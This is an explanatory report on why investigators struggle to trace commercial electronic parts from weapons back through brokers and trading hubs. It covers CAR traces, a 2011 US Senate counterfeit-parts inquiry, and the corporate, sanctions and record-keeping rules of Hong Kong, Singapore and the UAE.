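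A company explaining how its product got into a missile has a strong incentive to emphasize the limits of its control. Manufacturers do have some control. Analog Devices, for example, barred its distributors from selling to resellers. But Hayes reports no evidence that any manufacturer knew before a sale that its parts would end up in these weapons. A ban on resellers also affects only later sales, so it can't recover the name of a customer that nobody recorded in 2021.

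### How many buyers one part leaves

Suppose a manufacturer sells a lot of 10,000 voltage converters in equal shares to five distributors, and each distributor resells its 2,000 to 60 buyers, for 300 buyers in all. An investigator then finds one of the converters in a crashed drone.

The manufacturer's reply narrows the search to the five distributors. If all five answer and their invoices show the lot code, the investigator has a list of 300 companies, one of which bought the converter. If only three answer, the list has 180 names, and there is a 40% chance that the buyer isn't on it.

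The list of possible buyers gets much longer if the invoices show only the model number. If five distributors each sold the same model to 400 customers that year, out of several lots, there are 2,000 candidates. Suppose 1,700 of them never received anything from the lot in question. The invoices don't show which customers those are, so none of the 2,000 can be ruled out.

Some of the 300 buyers may also have resold their converters. If 50 of them are traders with 20 customers each, the converter could have gone to any of those 1,000 customers or to any of the 250 buyers that aren't traders. To list all 1,250 companies, the investigator needs answers from 56 firms (the manufacturer, five distributors and 50 traders). If every seller had recorded the converter's serial number, answers from three firms would be enough.

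The candidates aren't equally likely. If ten large buyers took half of the lot, a converter picked at random from it has a 50% chance of having come through one of them, so an investigator would start with those ten. This helps less if the drone's builder needed only a few dozen converters and bought them in small orders from several sellers.

### Mixed stock

The example assumes that a lot stays together until a distributor sells it. In practice, distributors also take parts back from customers. All 98 distributors in the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey accepted returns. Of the independent distributors and brokers, 66% also bought back customers' surplus, as did 29% of the authorised distributors. More than half of each group put returned or surplus parts back into stock.

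A distributor might sell a reel of chips to an assembler in March, buy half of it back in June and sell that half to a trader in July. The distributor's books then show two sales of the returned chips. An investigator who finds only the first sale could spend months asking the assembler about chips it no longer has.

Some distributors also keep identical parts from different suppliers in one bin, and the model number then isn't enough to tell which supplier a part came from. The survey found this practice at 23% of the independents and brokers and 9% of the authorised distributors, or about 16 of the 98 firms in total. Many distributors said they kept each lot in its own labelled packaging, which keeps the parts traceable.

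So only a minority of the distributors in this American survey, which covers 2005 to 2008, mixed their stock. But the risk grows with each seller a part passes through. If each of four sellers in a row had a 16% chance of mixing its stock, independently of the others, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one had.

### Exports that needed no licence

Governments keep files on the exports they license, which can help a trace, but most electronic parts have no such file. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security puts the goods it wants to control on the Commerce Control List, each under a classification number. Anything that falls under the Commerce Department's export rules but isn't on the list is EAR99. Most products the rules cover are EAR99, according to the department's International Trade Administration, and so are some of the parts CAR has found in weapons.

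The exporter has to work out for itself whether a prohibited buyer or purpose means it needs a licence for chips that otherwise wouldn't require one. If it sells them to an unsanctioned distributor in Hong Kong and knows of no military customer, it normally ships them without applying for a licence.

As a result, no official has reviewed the sale, and no government file contains a signed statement from the buyer about who will use the chips. The manufacturer may have asked for the user's name for its own purposes, as somebody evidently did for the Japanese flow monitors that went to Hong Kong, but no authority had to check the answer.

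European rules have a similar gap. The EU's dual-use regulation has a catch-all clause that can require a licence for unlisted goods if, for example, they may have a military use in a country under an arms embargo. CAR considers the clause narrow, partly because it is based more on the end user's location than on whether someone might later change the stated use. The clause also depends on the exporter having information about the end use, so an exporter that knows almost nothing about its distributor's customers has almost no information that would trigger it, unless it investigates.

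Governments have begun to pay more attention to cheap parts. The G7 countries and the EU keep a Common High Priority List of goods that Russia's arms industry is likely to seek, so that companies know which sales to check. Hayes reports that less than 10% of the components in CAR's sample of Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons fell outside the list, so it covers the right goods. But the version he describes dates from February 2024, and the European parts in the North Korean missiles had left for Hong Kong in 2017 and 2021.

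More licensing might not have completed those traces, since the export licence for the Dutch jet engines didn't lead the UN panel to their user. A licence file gives an investigator a name and a date, but the name's reliability depends on how well somebody checked it.

### Record-keeping rules for arms

There are rules on how long to keep records of weapons. The International Tracing Instrument sets periods of 20 and 30 years, while the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers a wider range of conventional weapons, requires only ten. Conflict Armament Research criticises these periods as inconsistent and too short for weapons.

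For electronic parts, ten years would usually be long enough. Even the Czech jet engine sales, among the oldest in the Yemen cases, would have fallen within that period.

The rules rarely help because neither the tracing instrument, which covers only small arms and light weapons, nor the treaty extends to a commercial relay or voltage regulator. Both are also addressed to governments, which can order arms makers and licensed dealers to keep records. A company that trades chips is subject only to the ordinary business law of the place where it is registered, which mostly covers taxes and accounts. An invoice for "5,000 pcs voltage regulator" may satisfy an accountant, but it doesn't identify the lot.

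Investigators can use a single well-kept archive to answer questions that come up later. CAR's trace requests between 2015 and 2019 brought in documents on the transfer of another 162 million items, mostly because some recipients had kept far more records than CAR had asked about. Most of those items must be ammunition, which comes in huge batches, so the total is not a count of successful traces.

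### Brokers who don't know, or won't say

When a part passes through four traders, each knows only the company it bought from and the company it sold to. A broker often holds no stock, so the parts can go straight from its supplier to its customer. The broker then never opens the box or sees the lot code, and its books show a model number, a quantity and a price.

A distributor may also not know what its customer wants the parts for. When the Bureau of Industry and Security asked distributors to sort the counterfeits they had found by primary end use, many had difficulty, partly because they didn't know the final use of what they sold. The Bureau ran this survey under a law that lets it require companies to answer, but that power may not help if the seller never asked its customer.

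Other brokers know who the customer is but don't disclose the name. A broker earns money by knowing who has a part and who wants one, and a supplier that learns the customer's name can sell to that customer directly next time. The broker has this reason to stay silent even when the customer is a hospital, so an investigator can't take silence as a sign of guilt.

There is little direct evidence of how often small brokers withhold names for this reason. Larger companies are careful with sales data, even when they dislike how their products have been used. In 2017, CAR traced commercial drones that Islamic State had modified to drop explosives on Iraqi troops. The manufacturer had electronically blocked its drones from operating in Iraq and Syria before CAR wrote to it, but it still didn't give CAR precise sales or export records.

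If a trading company closes, its customer list is likely to be lost. When a large distributor fails, a buyer or an administrator usually takes over its files, but a two-person brokerage might keep its invoices in one partner's email account. Company closures have ended some of CAR's traces even for weapons, where the companies tend to be larger.

### Buyers who give a plausible name

Some intermediaries are fronts for a sanctioned government. The US Treasury sanctioned the Iranian company Sahara Thunder in April 2024, saying that Iran's defence ministry ran it as a front and that it played a key role in financing the sale of thousands of Shahed drones to Russia. In a few cases, Russians set up companies abroad to buy components.

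These are some of the best-known cases, but Hayes reports that most of the intermediaries CAR has looked into have no direct link with the Russian, Iranian or North Korean authorities. They are commercial firms, including local distributors and online retailers, that sell the parts for profit. CAR could be missing some fronts, since a well-run front would look like an ordinary trader. The finding is still believable, because a sanctioned state that can buy chips from many ordinary sellers doesn't need to own one.

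Tracing parts through an ordinary trader is harder in one respect than tracing them through a front company. An investigator can link a front company to its owner without seeing an invoice, for example through a shared address, phone number or director. An ordinary trader's only connection with the weapon is that it once sold some parts to somebody, so if the record of that sale is missing, there may be nothing else to find.

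An ordinary-looking middleman also reassures suppliers further up the chain. JSC Morion is a Russian maker of oscillators, which keep time in electronic circuits, and CAR has found its products in several types of Russian missile. The United States sanctioned Morion in October 2024 and the EU followed in February 2025. According to trade data that Hayes cites, Morion still gets components from companies in Europe, North America and Asia through a Chinese company that ships them on to Russia. When Hayes wrote, the United States had sanctioned the Chinese company but the EU had not, so a European supplier that checked its customer against only the EU's list would have found no problem.

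A careful seller may ask who the final user is, but any buyer can supply a name. A dishonest buyer's best choice is a real electronics company that could well have ordered the parts. An hour of a compliance officer's time spent checking the name might use up the profit on an order worth a few hundred dollars.

An undercover test by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, showed how little some sellers ask about their customers. For the test, which it published in 2012, the GAO invented a company and got it admitted to two online platforms where vendors offer military-grade electronic parts. It then asked vendors for quotes on 16 parts, some with part numbers it knew to be fictitious, and received parts. The GAO was testing for counterfeits rather than careless vetting, but the vendors had sold to a customer that didn't exist, and a trace through one of those sales could have ended there.

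### A trace by a Senate committee

In March 2011 the US Senate Armed Services Committee began investigating counterfeit electronic parts in American military equipment. Because it could subpoena documents and witnesses, it had far more power to trace parts than CAR or a UN panel has. *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012), the record of a November 2011 hearing, explains how the committee's staff conducted the investigation.

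The staff asked large defence contractors and some of their testing companies for cases of suspected counterfeits over a two-year period. The companies reported 1,800 cases involving about a million parts. The staff picked about 100 cases and traced the parts back from each buyer to its seller, using more than 100,000 pages of purchase orders, invoices, test reports and other documents. More than 70% of these trails led to China. Nearly all the others led to places in Canada and the UK known for reselling parts from China.

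One of the longest traces began with a night-vision and targeting system for a Navy helicopter, the SH-60B. Raytheon had built the system with filters from Texas Spectrum Electronics, which bought the transistors for them in July 2010 from Technology Conservation Group, a company that recycles and sells electronics. Thomson Broadcast, a company in Massachusetts, had sent the transistors there as scrap, in 72 pounds of surplus. They seemed to be in their original packaging, so the recycler sold them as new. Thomson had bought them in 2008 from E-Warehouse in California, which had bought them from Pivotal Electronics in the UK. When the staff asked Pivotal for its source, it named Huajie Electronics in Shenzhen.

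The transistors passed through six holders before reaching Raytheon, one of them a scrap heap, and the committee's staff could name all six. Fairchild Semiconductor, the manufacturer named on the transistors, could not have started this trace. It told the committee that it didn't believe they were its products.

Another trail started with an ice detector on a Navy patrol aircraft, the P-8A. It ran from BAE Systems through companies in California and Florida to an affiliate of A Access Electronics in Shenzhen. In this case the committee also knew that the Florida company had wired payment to A Access's account at a Shenzhen bank. The payment is better evidence than a name on an invoice, because someone had to be there to collect it.

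These traces got so far partly because they went from buyer to seller, while CAR's go from seller to buyer. A company that has bought a part knows whom it paid and may have only one or two suppliers for that part, while a company that sells it may have hundreds of customers. In the example with the 10,000 converters, a trace from the manufacturer leaves 300 buyers, but any one of those buyers could identify its distributor from a single purchase order. CAR can't work this way with a missile, because the purchase order is in a North Korean or Russian factory.

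The importance of the committee's legal powers is less clear. Its chairman, Carl Levin, credited all the companies and agencies represented at the hearing with cooperating, without mentioning a subpoena. These companies sold to the Pentagon and had a strong interest in staying on good terms with Congress. Most were also victims of the fraud, whereas a broker that has sold chips to a drone maker might be admitting to an offence by answering. Pivotal, a British firm, answered even though a Senate subpoena would have been difficult to enforce against it.

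The results also don't give a success rate. Levin didn't explain how the staff chose its 100 cases out of 1,800, or how many traces were left incomplete. He said some traces were short. In one, the staff followed a faulty memory chip in a cockpit display from L-3 Communications to a distributor in California, and from there directly to Hong Dark Electronic Trade in Shenzhen.

That short trail led the staff to nearly 30 shipments from Hong Dark to the same distributor in 2009 and 2010, with more than 28,000 parts that ended up with L-3. The Senate Armed Services Committee's final report, *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012), came out the following May. By then the total from Hong Dark had reached about 84,000 suspect parts, according to IndustryWeek's column on the report, *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in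 Defense Industry* (2012).

The committee's own tracing stopped in Shenzhen. An official at the Chinese embassy told the staff that a negative result could damage relations between the two countries. The staff travelled to Hong Kong and applied to enter the mainland, but China refused, despite appeals from senior American diplomats. China's ambassador also declined an invitation to send somebody to the hearing. The committee knew the names of the Shenzhen sellers but could not visit them to ask where the parts had come from.

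Congress responded with a law that required defence contractors to report suspected counterfeits within 60 days and to buy parts from the manufacturer, its authorised dealers or trusted suppliers wherever those had the part. The Pentagon began to require reports from its own agencies in 2013 and from contractors in 2014, according to GAO's *Counterfeit Parts*. In May 2026 Grassley (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that officials and experts considered counterfeits a growing concern. These rules work only through the buyer. A contractor has to know its sources because the Pentagon can refuse to pay it, but a broker in Hong Kong has no such pressure to keep a record when its customers never ask where a part came from or care where it goes next.

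## What makes Hong Kong, Singapore and the UAE hard places to continue a trace?

A trading company in Hong Kong, Singapore or Dubai can legally ignore a letter from CAR. Its invoices may still exist, though, and the local police, customs or tax office can often demand them. Continuing a trace therefore depends a good deal on what would lead a government to demand those records, and on how much it knows about the companies on its register.

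### Hong Kong

Hong Kong was the world's fifth-largest trader of goods in 2025, with 3% of the world total, according to World Trade Organization figures in *HK rises to 5th largest trading entity* (2026). Its exports came to HK$5,240 billion (about US$670 billion), according to the Hong Kong Census and Statistics Department's *External merchandise trade statistics for December 2025* (2026). Exports of electrical machinery and parts rose by HK$376 billion, or 17.2%, which implies a total of about HK$2,560 billion, nearly half of the city's exports. HKTDC (2026), the city's trade-promotion body, puts the share above 70% for the broader category of electronics.

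Hong Kong makes very little of what it exports. Re-exports were 98% of its exports to Japan in 2025, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Summary of Hong Kong's Merchandise Trade with Japan* (2026). Japan is only one customer, but Hong Kong has few factories left, so the share for all its exports is probably similar. Exports in the first five months of 2026 were 36% higher than a year earlier, according to the Hong Kong government's *External Merchandise Trade Statistics for May 2026* (2026), and HKTDC credits much of the growth to demand for AI hardware.

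A US$5,000 chip order is about one part in 65 million of a year's electrical exports. A firm that buys regulators from Germany and sends them to Shenzhen a week later looks like thousands of others, nearly all of which do ordinary business.

Such a firm is also easy to set up. Hayes points out that it needs no physical office and that its ultimate owner doesn't have to live in the city. Directors and shareholders can live abroad too, according to *Hong Kong export controls*, guidance from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The company must have a secretary in Hong Kong, but it can hire a secretarial firm that handles the paperwork for many clients. An investigator who visits the last known custodian's address may therefore find a receptionist who has never seen the goods. BIS warns exporters that shipping to a secretarial firm creates a risk of diversion. In June 2024 the United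 States added eight Hong Kong addresses to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed parties, because of shell companies that used several corporate identities, according to Heinichen and Dulberg's *Hong Kong Addresses Added to Entity List*.

North Korea has used secretarial firms in this way. By 2013, the UN panel had noticed Leader International Trading, which was contacting buyers and suppliers for a North Korean arms dealer. The company's registered address was a secretarial firm, and it left the register in 2016. Glocom, the supposedly Malaysian company, had a Hong Kong arm that was also registered at a secretarial firm and helped its North Korean parent find electronic parts for military communications equipment, according to Asia Times. Kharon's *North Korea Leverages Hong Kong Corporate Law, Conducts Cyberattacks, U.N. Panel Finds* reports that in a 2019 case about North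 Korean coal, a payment of $760,000 went through Huitong Minerals, a company based in Hong Kong but registered in Anguilla. An investigator who looked only in the Hong Kong register might not have found its owners.

Hong Kong later tightened its rules, and since March 2018 companies incorporated there have had to keep a register of their "significant controllers", mainly people who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes. The Hong Kong Companies Registry tells companies to identify the person behind any nominee or foreign holding company. According to Kharon, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, still found in 2019 that the city's incorporation rules and gaps in enforcement had helped North Korea.

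The register is of little use to an outside investigator. The company keeps it without filing a copy, and only Hong Kong agencies such as the police, customs and the tax office may inspect it. They may inspect it for work on money laundering or terrorist financing, according to Legalmondo's *Ultimate Beneficial Owners in Hong Kong*, so tracing a shipment of relays might not qualify. Four partners with exactly 25% each would not count as controllers through their shares alone. Directors can also now keep their home addresses and full identity numbers out of public searches, as DLA Piper's *Limited private companies* explains.

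Still, a Hong Kong officer with a suitable reason could learn the owner's name quickly. Each company must designate a representative to help officers with inspections, either a Hong Kong resident from within the company or a licensed professional. Anonymous ownership is therefore a smaller obstacle for the authorities than for CAR.

The customer's name may also be on file. The Inland Revenue Ordinance requires businesses to keep records for at least seven years, and traders in goods must be able to show the tax office who they bought from and sold to. These records don't need to include lot codes, but they could often identify the next holder. For older parts, however, the seven years can run out. The European company shipped one of the parts in the North Korean missiles to Hong Kong in December 2017, so the distributor could probably have discarded its records by early 2025, months after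 CAR found the part.

#### Hong Kong and other countries' sanctions

In October 2022, after remarks by American officials, the Hong Kong government stated in *Government spokesman responds to media enquiries* (2022) that it fully enforces UN sanctions but does not implement sanctions that other governments impose unilaterally, and has no legal authority to act on them.

This makes a large difference in traces from Russian weapons. The UN has no sanctions on Russia over the war in Ukraine, since Russia can veto them. A Hong Kong broker that sells uncontrolled chips to a Russian buyer may risk American sanctions, but it has probably committed no offence in Hong Kong. A customs officer would then have no crime to investigate, and so no obvious reason to ask for the broker's invoices.

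Critics think the city's government uses the distinction as an excuse. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hong Kong* (2025) calls the city an evasion hub and says the United States sanctioned 64 Hong Kong entities in the first three quarters of 2025 for helping to sell Iranian oil. It also found that the city's exports of foundational semiconductors (older, simpler types) to Russia kept rising in 2024, although its total exports there fell. The commission advises Congress and takes a hard line on China, and much of its evidence concerns trade that American rules forbid but Hong Kong's may not.

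The commission's argument is stronger on North Korea, because Hong Kong itself says that the UN sanctions on that country bind it. The commission contrasts Hong Kong's close work with mainland police against fraud aimed at Chinese citizens with what it calls inaction on sanctions evasion. That is a fair comparison of priorities, though it doesn't show that officials knew about any particular shipment. CAR found no evidence that officials knew about the transactions it traced, but it works mostly from manufacturers' replies and trade data, which wouldn't usually show what officials knew.

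Questions from the UN can also take a less direct route, because Hong Kong is not a UN member state. When the Yemen panel had questions about engines sold to a Hong Kong company, it asked China. Some Hong Kong companies do answer. According to Kharon, Qingdao Global Shipping gave the North Korea panel documents to explain a payment it had received from an account linked to the coal deals.

#### Hong Kong's licences and American checks

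Hong Kong has its own export-control law, which is stricter than most in covering imports as well as exports. Goods on the usual international control lists can need a licence for both, according to the International Trade Administration's *Strategic Trade Controls for Exports to Hong Kong & Macau*. Licence applicants must keep the original end-user statement, and officials may contact the end user to check it, according to a 2019 circular from the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department. Customs officers also inspect consignments before or after the department grants a licence.

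A listed chip should therefore have papers in Hong Kong as well as in the exporting country. Before shipping many listed items, an American exporter must obtain a copy of the Hong Kong import licence or a statement that the goods don't need one. An unlisted relay may have no such papers in either place.

BIS also has an export control officer in Hong Kong who can make end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that exported goods are at the location and with the party listed in the paperwork. Since December 2020 the United States has treated exports to Hong Kong as exports to China for licensing. The national emergency behind that policy lapsed in July 2026. The Hong Kong government's *Statement of HKSAR Government on decision of the United States* (2026) welcomed this as a "positive shift", but the State Department told AP that the 2020 order otherwise remained in effect.

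BIS checks very few exports after shipment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS approved 642 post-shipment visits to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, about one for every 14,600 of the 9.35 million exports. This ratio makes the system look weaker than it is, because most exports are harmless and officials pick the risky ones to check. But 23 of the visits, for goods worth $1.75 million, never took place, and managers didn't know this until the audit. The auditors blamed poor oversight in Washington rather than obstruction in Hong Kong or Beijing.

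BIS rates a check "unverified" when its officer can't finish it, for instance because the company isn't at its address, refuses access or can't account for the goods. This is the official equivalent of a trace that can't be continued. If the host government stalls a check for 60 days, BIS policy is to put the company on its Unverified List, and after a further 60-day process the company can end up on the Entity List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to China*. Being listed would hurt a real business much more than a shell company.

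### Singapore

Singapore is the world's second-busiest container port and its largest transshipment hub, according to The Star's *Singapore to amend Free Trade Zones Act to combat illegal trading activities* (2023). These rankings are only a rough guide to the chip trade, because chips are small and valuable enough to go by air. The country has ten free-trade zones, where traders can store goods and send them on without paying the usual import taxes. In October 2023 the government proposed to license the companies that run the zones, regulate cargo handlers and give customs more powers there.

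Singapore's company law gives an investigator slightly more to work with than Hong Kong's. Every company must have at least one director who ordinarily lives in Singapore, so the local courts can reach somebody, though that director may be a hired nominee who knows little about the business. Since 2020 companies have also had to file the names of their controllers in a central register, which is open to the police but not the public.

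Singapore's formal position on other countries' sanctions resembles Hong Kong's. Singapore Customs' *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies* (April 2025), a joint advisory to traders, described the country's controls as aligned with the multilateral export-control regimes and UN sanctions. Reed Smith's *Singapore targets businesses and individuals violating or circumventing other countries export controls* explains that the authorities have no duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls. But the advisory warned that the authorities would not let companies use Singapore to evade such controls.

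Singapore has gone further than Hong Kong on Russia. In March 2022, without a UN resolution, it restricted exports of military goods and of controlled electronics, computers and telecommunications equipment. A 2024 Singapore government presentation lists Russia among the destinations under trade prohibitions. Singapore bans all trade with North Korea, according to Feroz (2025) in *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls*.

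#### The Strategic Goods (Control) Act

Singapore's main export-control law, in force since January 2003, covers exports, goods in transit and brokering. It therefore applies to traders that never handle the goods, which are the hardest to trace. Singapore Customs' *Enforcement* page describes a company that arranged for expired ammunition to go from one foreign country to another for disposal without registering as a broker. The company paid a sum to settle the offence. A first conviction for moving strategic goods without a permit can bring two years in prison and a fine of S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater.

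However, the law applies only to listed goods. Singapore's list follows the EU's list of dual-use items, according to Singapore Customs' *Changes to the Strategic Goods Control Legislations* (2025), so a general-purpose voltage regulator would normally be on neither. Someone who brokers ordinary regulators doesn't have to register.

Prosecutors in Singapore can also bring cheating charges when a buyer lies about the end user. In July 2018 Hydronav, a Singapore company, sent a seabed-mapping sonar system to Myanmar without the required permit. The designated end user was the Myanmar navy's hydrographic centre, according to The Online Citizen (2023), although prosecutors accepted that there was no evidence of military use. They also charged two men with cheating. According to Hogan Lovells' *Recent Singapore decisions highlight sanctions and export controls enforcement*, the men were accused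 of telling the seller, Kongsberg Maritime, that an Indonesian company would be the end user, and then filing a false police report in Indonesia to make Kongsberg believe the system had been stolen there.

A false theft report is an unusually effective way to end a trace, because the seller could have shown a police document to anyone who asked. The case progressed because customs received a complaint, and officers raided Hydronav's premises in October 2020.

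The cheating charge is useful because the offence is lying to the seller, so a prosecutor can in principle bring it even if the goods were on no Singapore list and the buyer was trying to evade an American rule. Singapore has since brought fraud charges over the alleged end users of servers, and Stratfor's *Enforcement Action Highlights AI Chip Transshipment Risk* (2026) reports new ones in July 2026. But the cheating charge only works if the seller asked who the user was, so it would not cover a broker who bought 2,000 relays without being asked.

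#### Records and speed

Traders in Singapore generally have to keep their documents for five years, two fewer than in Hong Kong. One of the Japanese flow monitors that matched the drones in Saudi Arabia had gone to a Singapore company in 2013. That company could have discarded its papers in 2018, the year before the attacks.

Singapore Customs (2025) told traders to describe their goods more fully in permit applications so that it could see cargo flows better. This could eventually help with traces, since a description that includes the maker and model is far easier to match with a part than one that says only "electronic components".

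Singapore Customs also shares intelligence on strategic goods offences with foreign governments, as far as each side's law allows. It cites the case of a Singaporean who received 57 months in prison after a local court sent them to the United States to face charges over an attempt to buy arms for a terrorist organisation. This cooperation is between governments and concerns offences, so it doesn't directly help a private body asking about an unlisted chip.

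Stricter checks have drawbacks for a country that depends on trade. Giam, a member of parliament, argued in *Safeguarding Trade Integrity Without Burdening SMEs* that under a bill on trade certificates, one poor document could stall an entire shipment, and that fines of up to S$100,000 might drive small firms out of some trade. He was speaking about certificates for preferential tariffs, but the same objection applies to end-user checks, because a hub that held up every small order for them would lose business to ports that didn't.

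### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE re-exported goods worth about 734 billion dirhams (roughly US$200 billion) in 2024, less than a third of the value of Hong Kong's exports. The UAE figure covers everything except oil, including gold, jewellery and cars, so electronics are only part of it.

The UAE has more than 40 free zones, areas with their own company rules where foreigners have long been able to own a business outright. Each zone has an authority that licenses companies. Hayes names the firm that took payments under the Iranian drone agreements as Generation Trading FZE. "FZE" stands for "free zone establishment", a company type with a single owner, but an investigator can't tell from those letters which zone the firm belongs to.

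Since 2020, UAE federal rules have required most companies to give their registrar the names of the people who ultimately own or control them. This requirement goes further than Hong Kong's, where companies keep the list themselves. But the UAE's information is spread over dozens of registrars, and the public can't search it. An investigator with only a trading name may first have to work out which registrar to ask, and two zones could each have a company with nearly the same name.

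The UAE applies UN sanctions and keeps its own terrorism list, but it has not joined the American and European sanctions on Russia. Its export-control law, Federal Decree-Law No. 43 of 2021, requires permits for listed goods that could contribute to weapons programmes. As in Hong Kong and Singapore, most chips found in drones would not be on the export-control list.

Western governments have pressed the UAE about re-exports to Russia since 2022, and American, British and EU officials travelled there together in September 2023. Emirati officials replied that the country abided by UN sanctions and was monitoring exports of dual-use goods. In a May 2025 AI agreement with the United States, the UAE committed to align its national security rules more closely with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. The agreement gives Washington more influence over advanced chips,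 which the UAE is eager to buy, than over a cheap relay that a Dubai trader can order from anywhere.

The US Commerce Department posts an export control officer in Dubai too, so American end-use checks are possible. Record-keeping rules are reasonable on paper, because the corporate tax law that took effect in 2023 requires businesses to keep records for seven years. For earlier sales, an investigator would have to rely on other rules, most of which set shorter periods.

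The best evidence of what the UAE authorities can do is the shipment of servo motors they stopped in Abu Dhabi in 2018. But the shipment was bound for territory held by the Houthis, whom the UAE was then fighting. The UAE wouldn't have the same reason to search a box of microcontrollers going to Moscow.

### The same part in three places

Suppose CAR finds an unlisted voltage regulator in a Russian missile, and the manufacturer's reply leads to a small trading company. If the company is in Hong Kong, its tax records probably name its customer, but the sale broke no local law, so no official has a reason to look. If the company is in Singapore, that country's restrictions on Russia don't cover the regulator, since it isn't a controlled item. The police might still act if the company lied to its supplier about the end user, and the supplier would be the obvious one to complain. If the company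 is in the UAE, CAR would first have to establish which authority registered it. The outcome would then depend more on whether the government wanted to help.

If the missile is North Korean, UN sanctions apply, and all three governments have accepted a duty to enforce them. Hong Kong's argument about unilateral sanctions does not apply, and a government's request should in theory give access to the company's records. The European parts in the North Korean missiles are therefore the best test of Hong Kong's stated position on UN sanctions. The Hong Kong distributor's records of the later shipment, from 2021, should exist until about 2028.

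## What has carried a trace past the broker?

Investigators have found the next company in a chain without seeing the broker's invoices. They have used customs records from the buyer's country, bank payment records, and other parts makers' sales to the same firm, where these were available. Usually they can identify a likely company but can't prove that a particular chip passed through it.

### Comparing many traces

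The simplest method is triangulation, in which CAR compares manufacturers' replies about many parts. For example, an investigator might take three parts from one drone and receive from each manufacturer a list of the distributors that could have bought its part.

| Part | Possible first buyers |
|---|---|
| Voltage regulator | A, B, C, D |
| Relay | B, D, E |
| Amplifier | A, B, F |

After the first two replies, B and D are both still possible. The third reply rules out D, which leaves only B.

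This is correct only if one of the listed firms supplied all three parts. A trader, T, could instead have bought the regulator from A, the relay from E and the amplifier from F, and sold all three to the drone's builder. T would be on none of the lists, because it never bought from a manufacturer. The replies would be the same, even though B had nothing to do with the drone.

Missing or incomplete replies also cause problems. If the amplifier's maker doesn't answer, the investigator can't choose between B and D. If it answers but leaves out B by mistake, no firm is on all three lists, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the parts had no common source. With real replies, it's probably safer to count how many lists each firm is on than to rule out every firm missing from one.

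An overlap means less when the firm is large, as with the wholesalers in the North Korean missile traces. A distributor that stocks 80% of all brands would be on all three of three unrelated lists about 51% of the time, and on all ten of ten lists about 11% of the time. So when CAR follows hundreds of component chains to a handful of large distributors, this may be partly because those firms sell most of the parts.

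No manufacturer could make this comparison alone, because each knows only its own customers. Spleeters gave this as a reason for companies to pool their data through CAR. He also told the Senate subcommittee that strict confidentiality clauses sometimes prevent companies from sharing what they know. He asked the companies to consider waiving those clauses once their parts turn up in weapons.

His most practical request was that manufacturers require point-of-sale data, a distributor's record of whom it sold to. In the example, the regulator's maker would then see T among A's customers, the relay's maker among E's, and the amplifier's maker among F's. T would be on all three lists, though other customers might be too.

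CAR also compares whole weapons. In July 2022 its team examined a Ka-52 helicopter, several cruise missiles, drones and communications equipment for recently made components they had in common (Conflict Armament Research, *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems*, 2022). Four models of missile that CAR documented that month contained the same satellite-navigation unit, the SN-99, and CAR identified its maker as KB Navis, a Russian company. An investigator can then look for KB Navis's suppliers, which is much simpler than tracing every chip on the circuit boards separately.

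### Customs and shipping records

Once investigators know the Russian buyer, they can work backwards from it, as the Senate Armed Services Committee's staff did with purchase orders. CAR uses a method it calls trade mapping, looking up known buyers in commercial collections of customs records to check whether they are still getting electronics through other countries.

KB Navis at first bought navigation equipment from a subsidiary in Europe. According to trade records that CAR analysed, its purchases in Europe stopped immediately after February 2022. At the same time, its trade in navigation equipment and microelectronics with a company in China grew significantly. Companies in China and Hong Kong already supplied a large share of its imports before the invasion, and their share rose in 2023 and 2024.

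These records identify a seller that a manufacturer's reply might never have identified. But they don't show where the parts in the missiles of July 2022 came from, because KB Navis must have bought most of those before its trade moved to China. Trade mapping is better for finding the current supplier than for completing the trace of an old part.

The same is true of Morion, the oscillator maker that still gets foreign components through a Chinese company. Before 2022 it had won 395 contracts to supply firms in Russia's missile, rocket and aerospace industry, so many of its products almost certainly go to those firms. But a shipment of Swiss or Korean parts to Morion today doesn't show how the parts in any particular oscillator got there.

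Customs records also have a gap where component traces tend to stop. Suppose a German manufacturer sells 5,000 regulators to a distributor in Hong Kong, which sells them to a local trading company, which ships them to Moscow. German export records may show the first sale and Russian import records the last, but the middle sale crosses no border, so it leaves no customs record. An investigator might notice that both Hong Kong companies handled the same model in the same month, but many other companies might have handled it that month too.

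Even the cross-border records are patchy. FAS's *Tracking Proliferation through Trade Data* lists the 17 countries covered by Datamyne, a commercial trade database, which include Russia, India and the United States but not Hong Kong, Singapore or the UAE. Researchers therefore see shipments from a hub to Russia mostly through Russian records. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so it is hard to check how complete the commercial copies of its records are.

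Company registers can fill in some of what customs records leave out. Vest Ost, a Russian firm that imports parts for a supplier of Russian defence companies, bought from King-Pai Technology, a Hong Kong company that the United States put on its Entity List in June 2022. Kharon's *Chinese Companies Supply Western Electronics to Firms That Procure for Russian Military* reports that Vest Ost also bought from 3HC Semiconductors, another Hong Kong company, and that the same person wholly owned both sellers. Checking only 3HC's name against the Entity List would not have revealed this connection.

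Kharon's *Chinese Firms Help Russia Acquire Military Items, U.S. Intelligence Report Says* describes a similar group of exporters, owned by two businessmen and located in one office suite in central Hong Kong. They shipped microelectronics to Russian customers, some of which supplied sanctioned users. Kharon sells this kind of screening, so it benefits when companies worry about hidden links, but ownership and addresses are fairly easy to verify.

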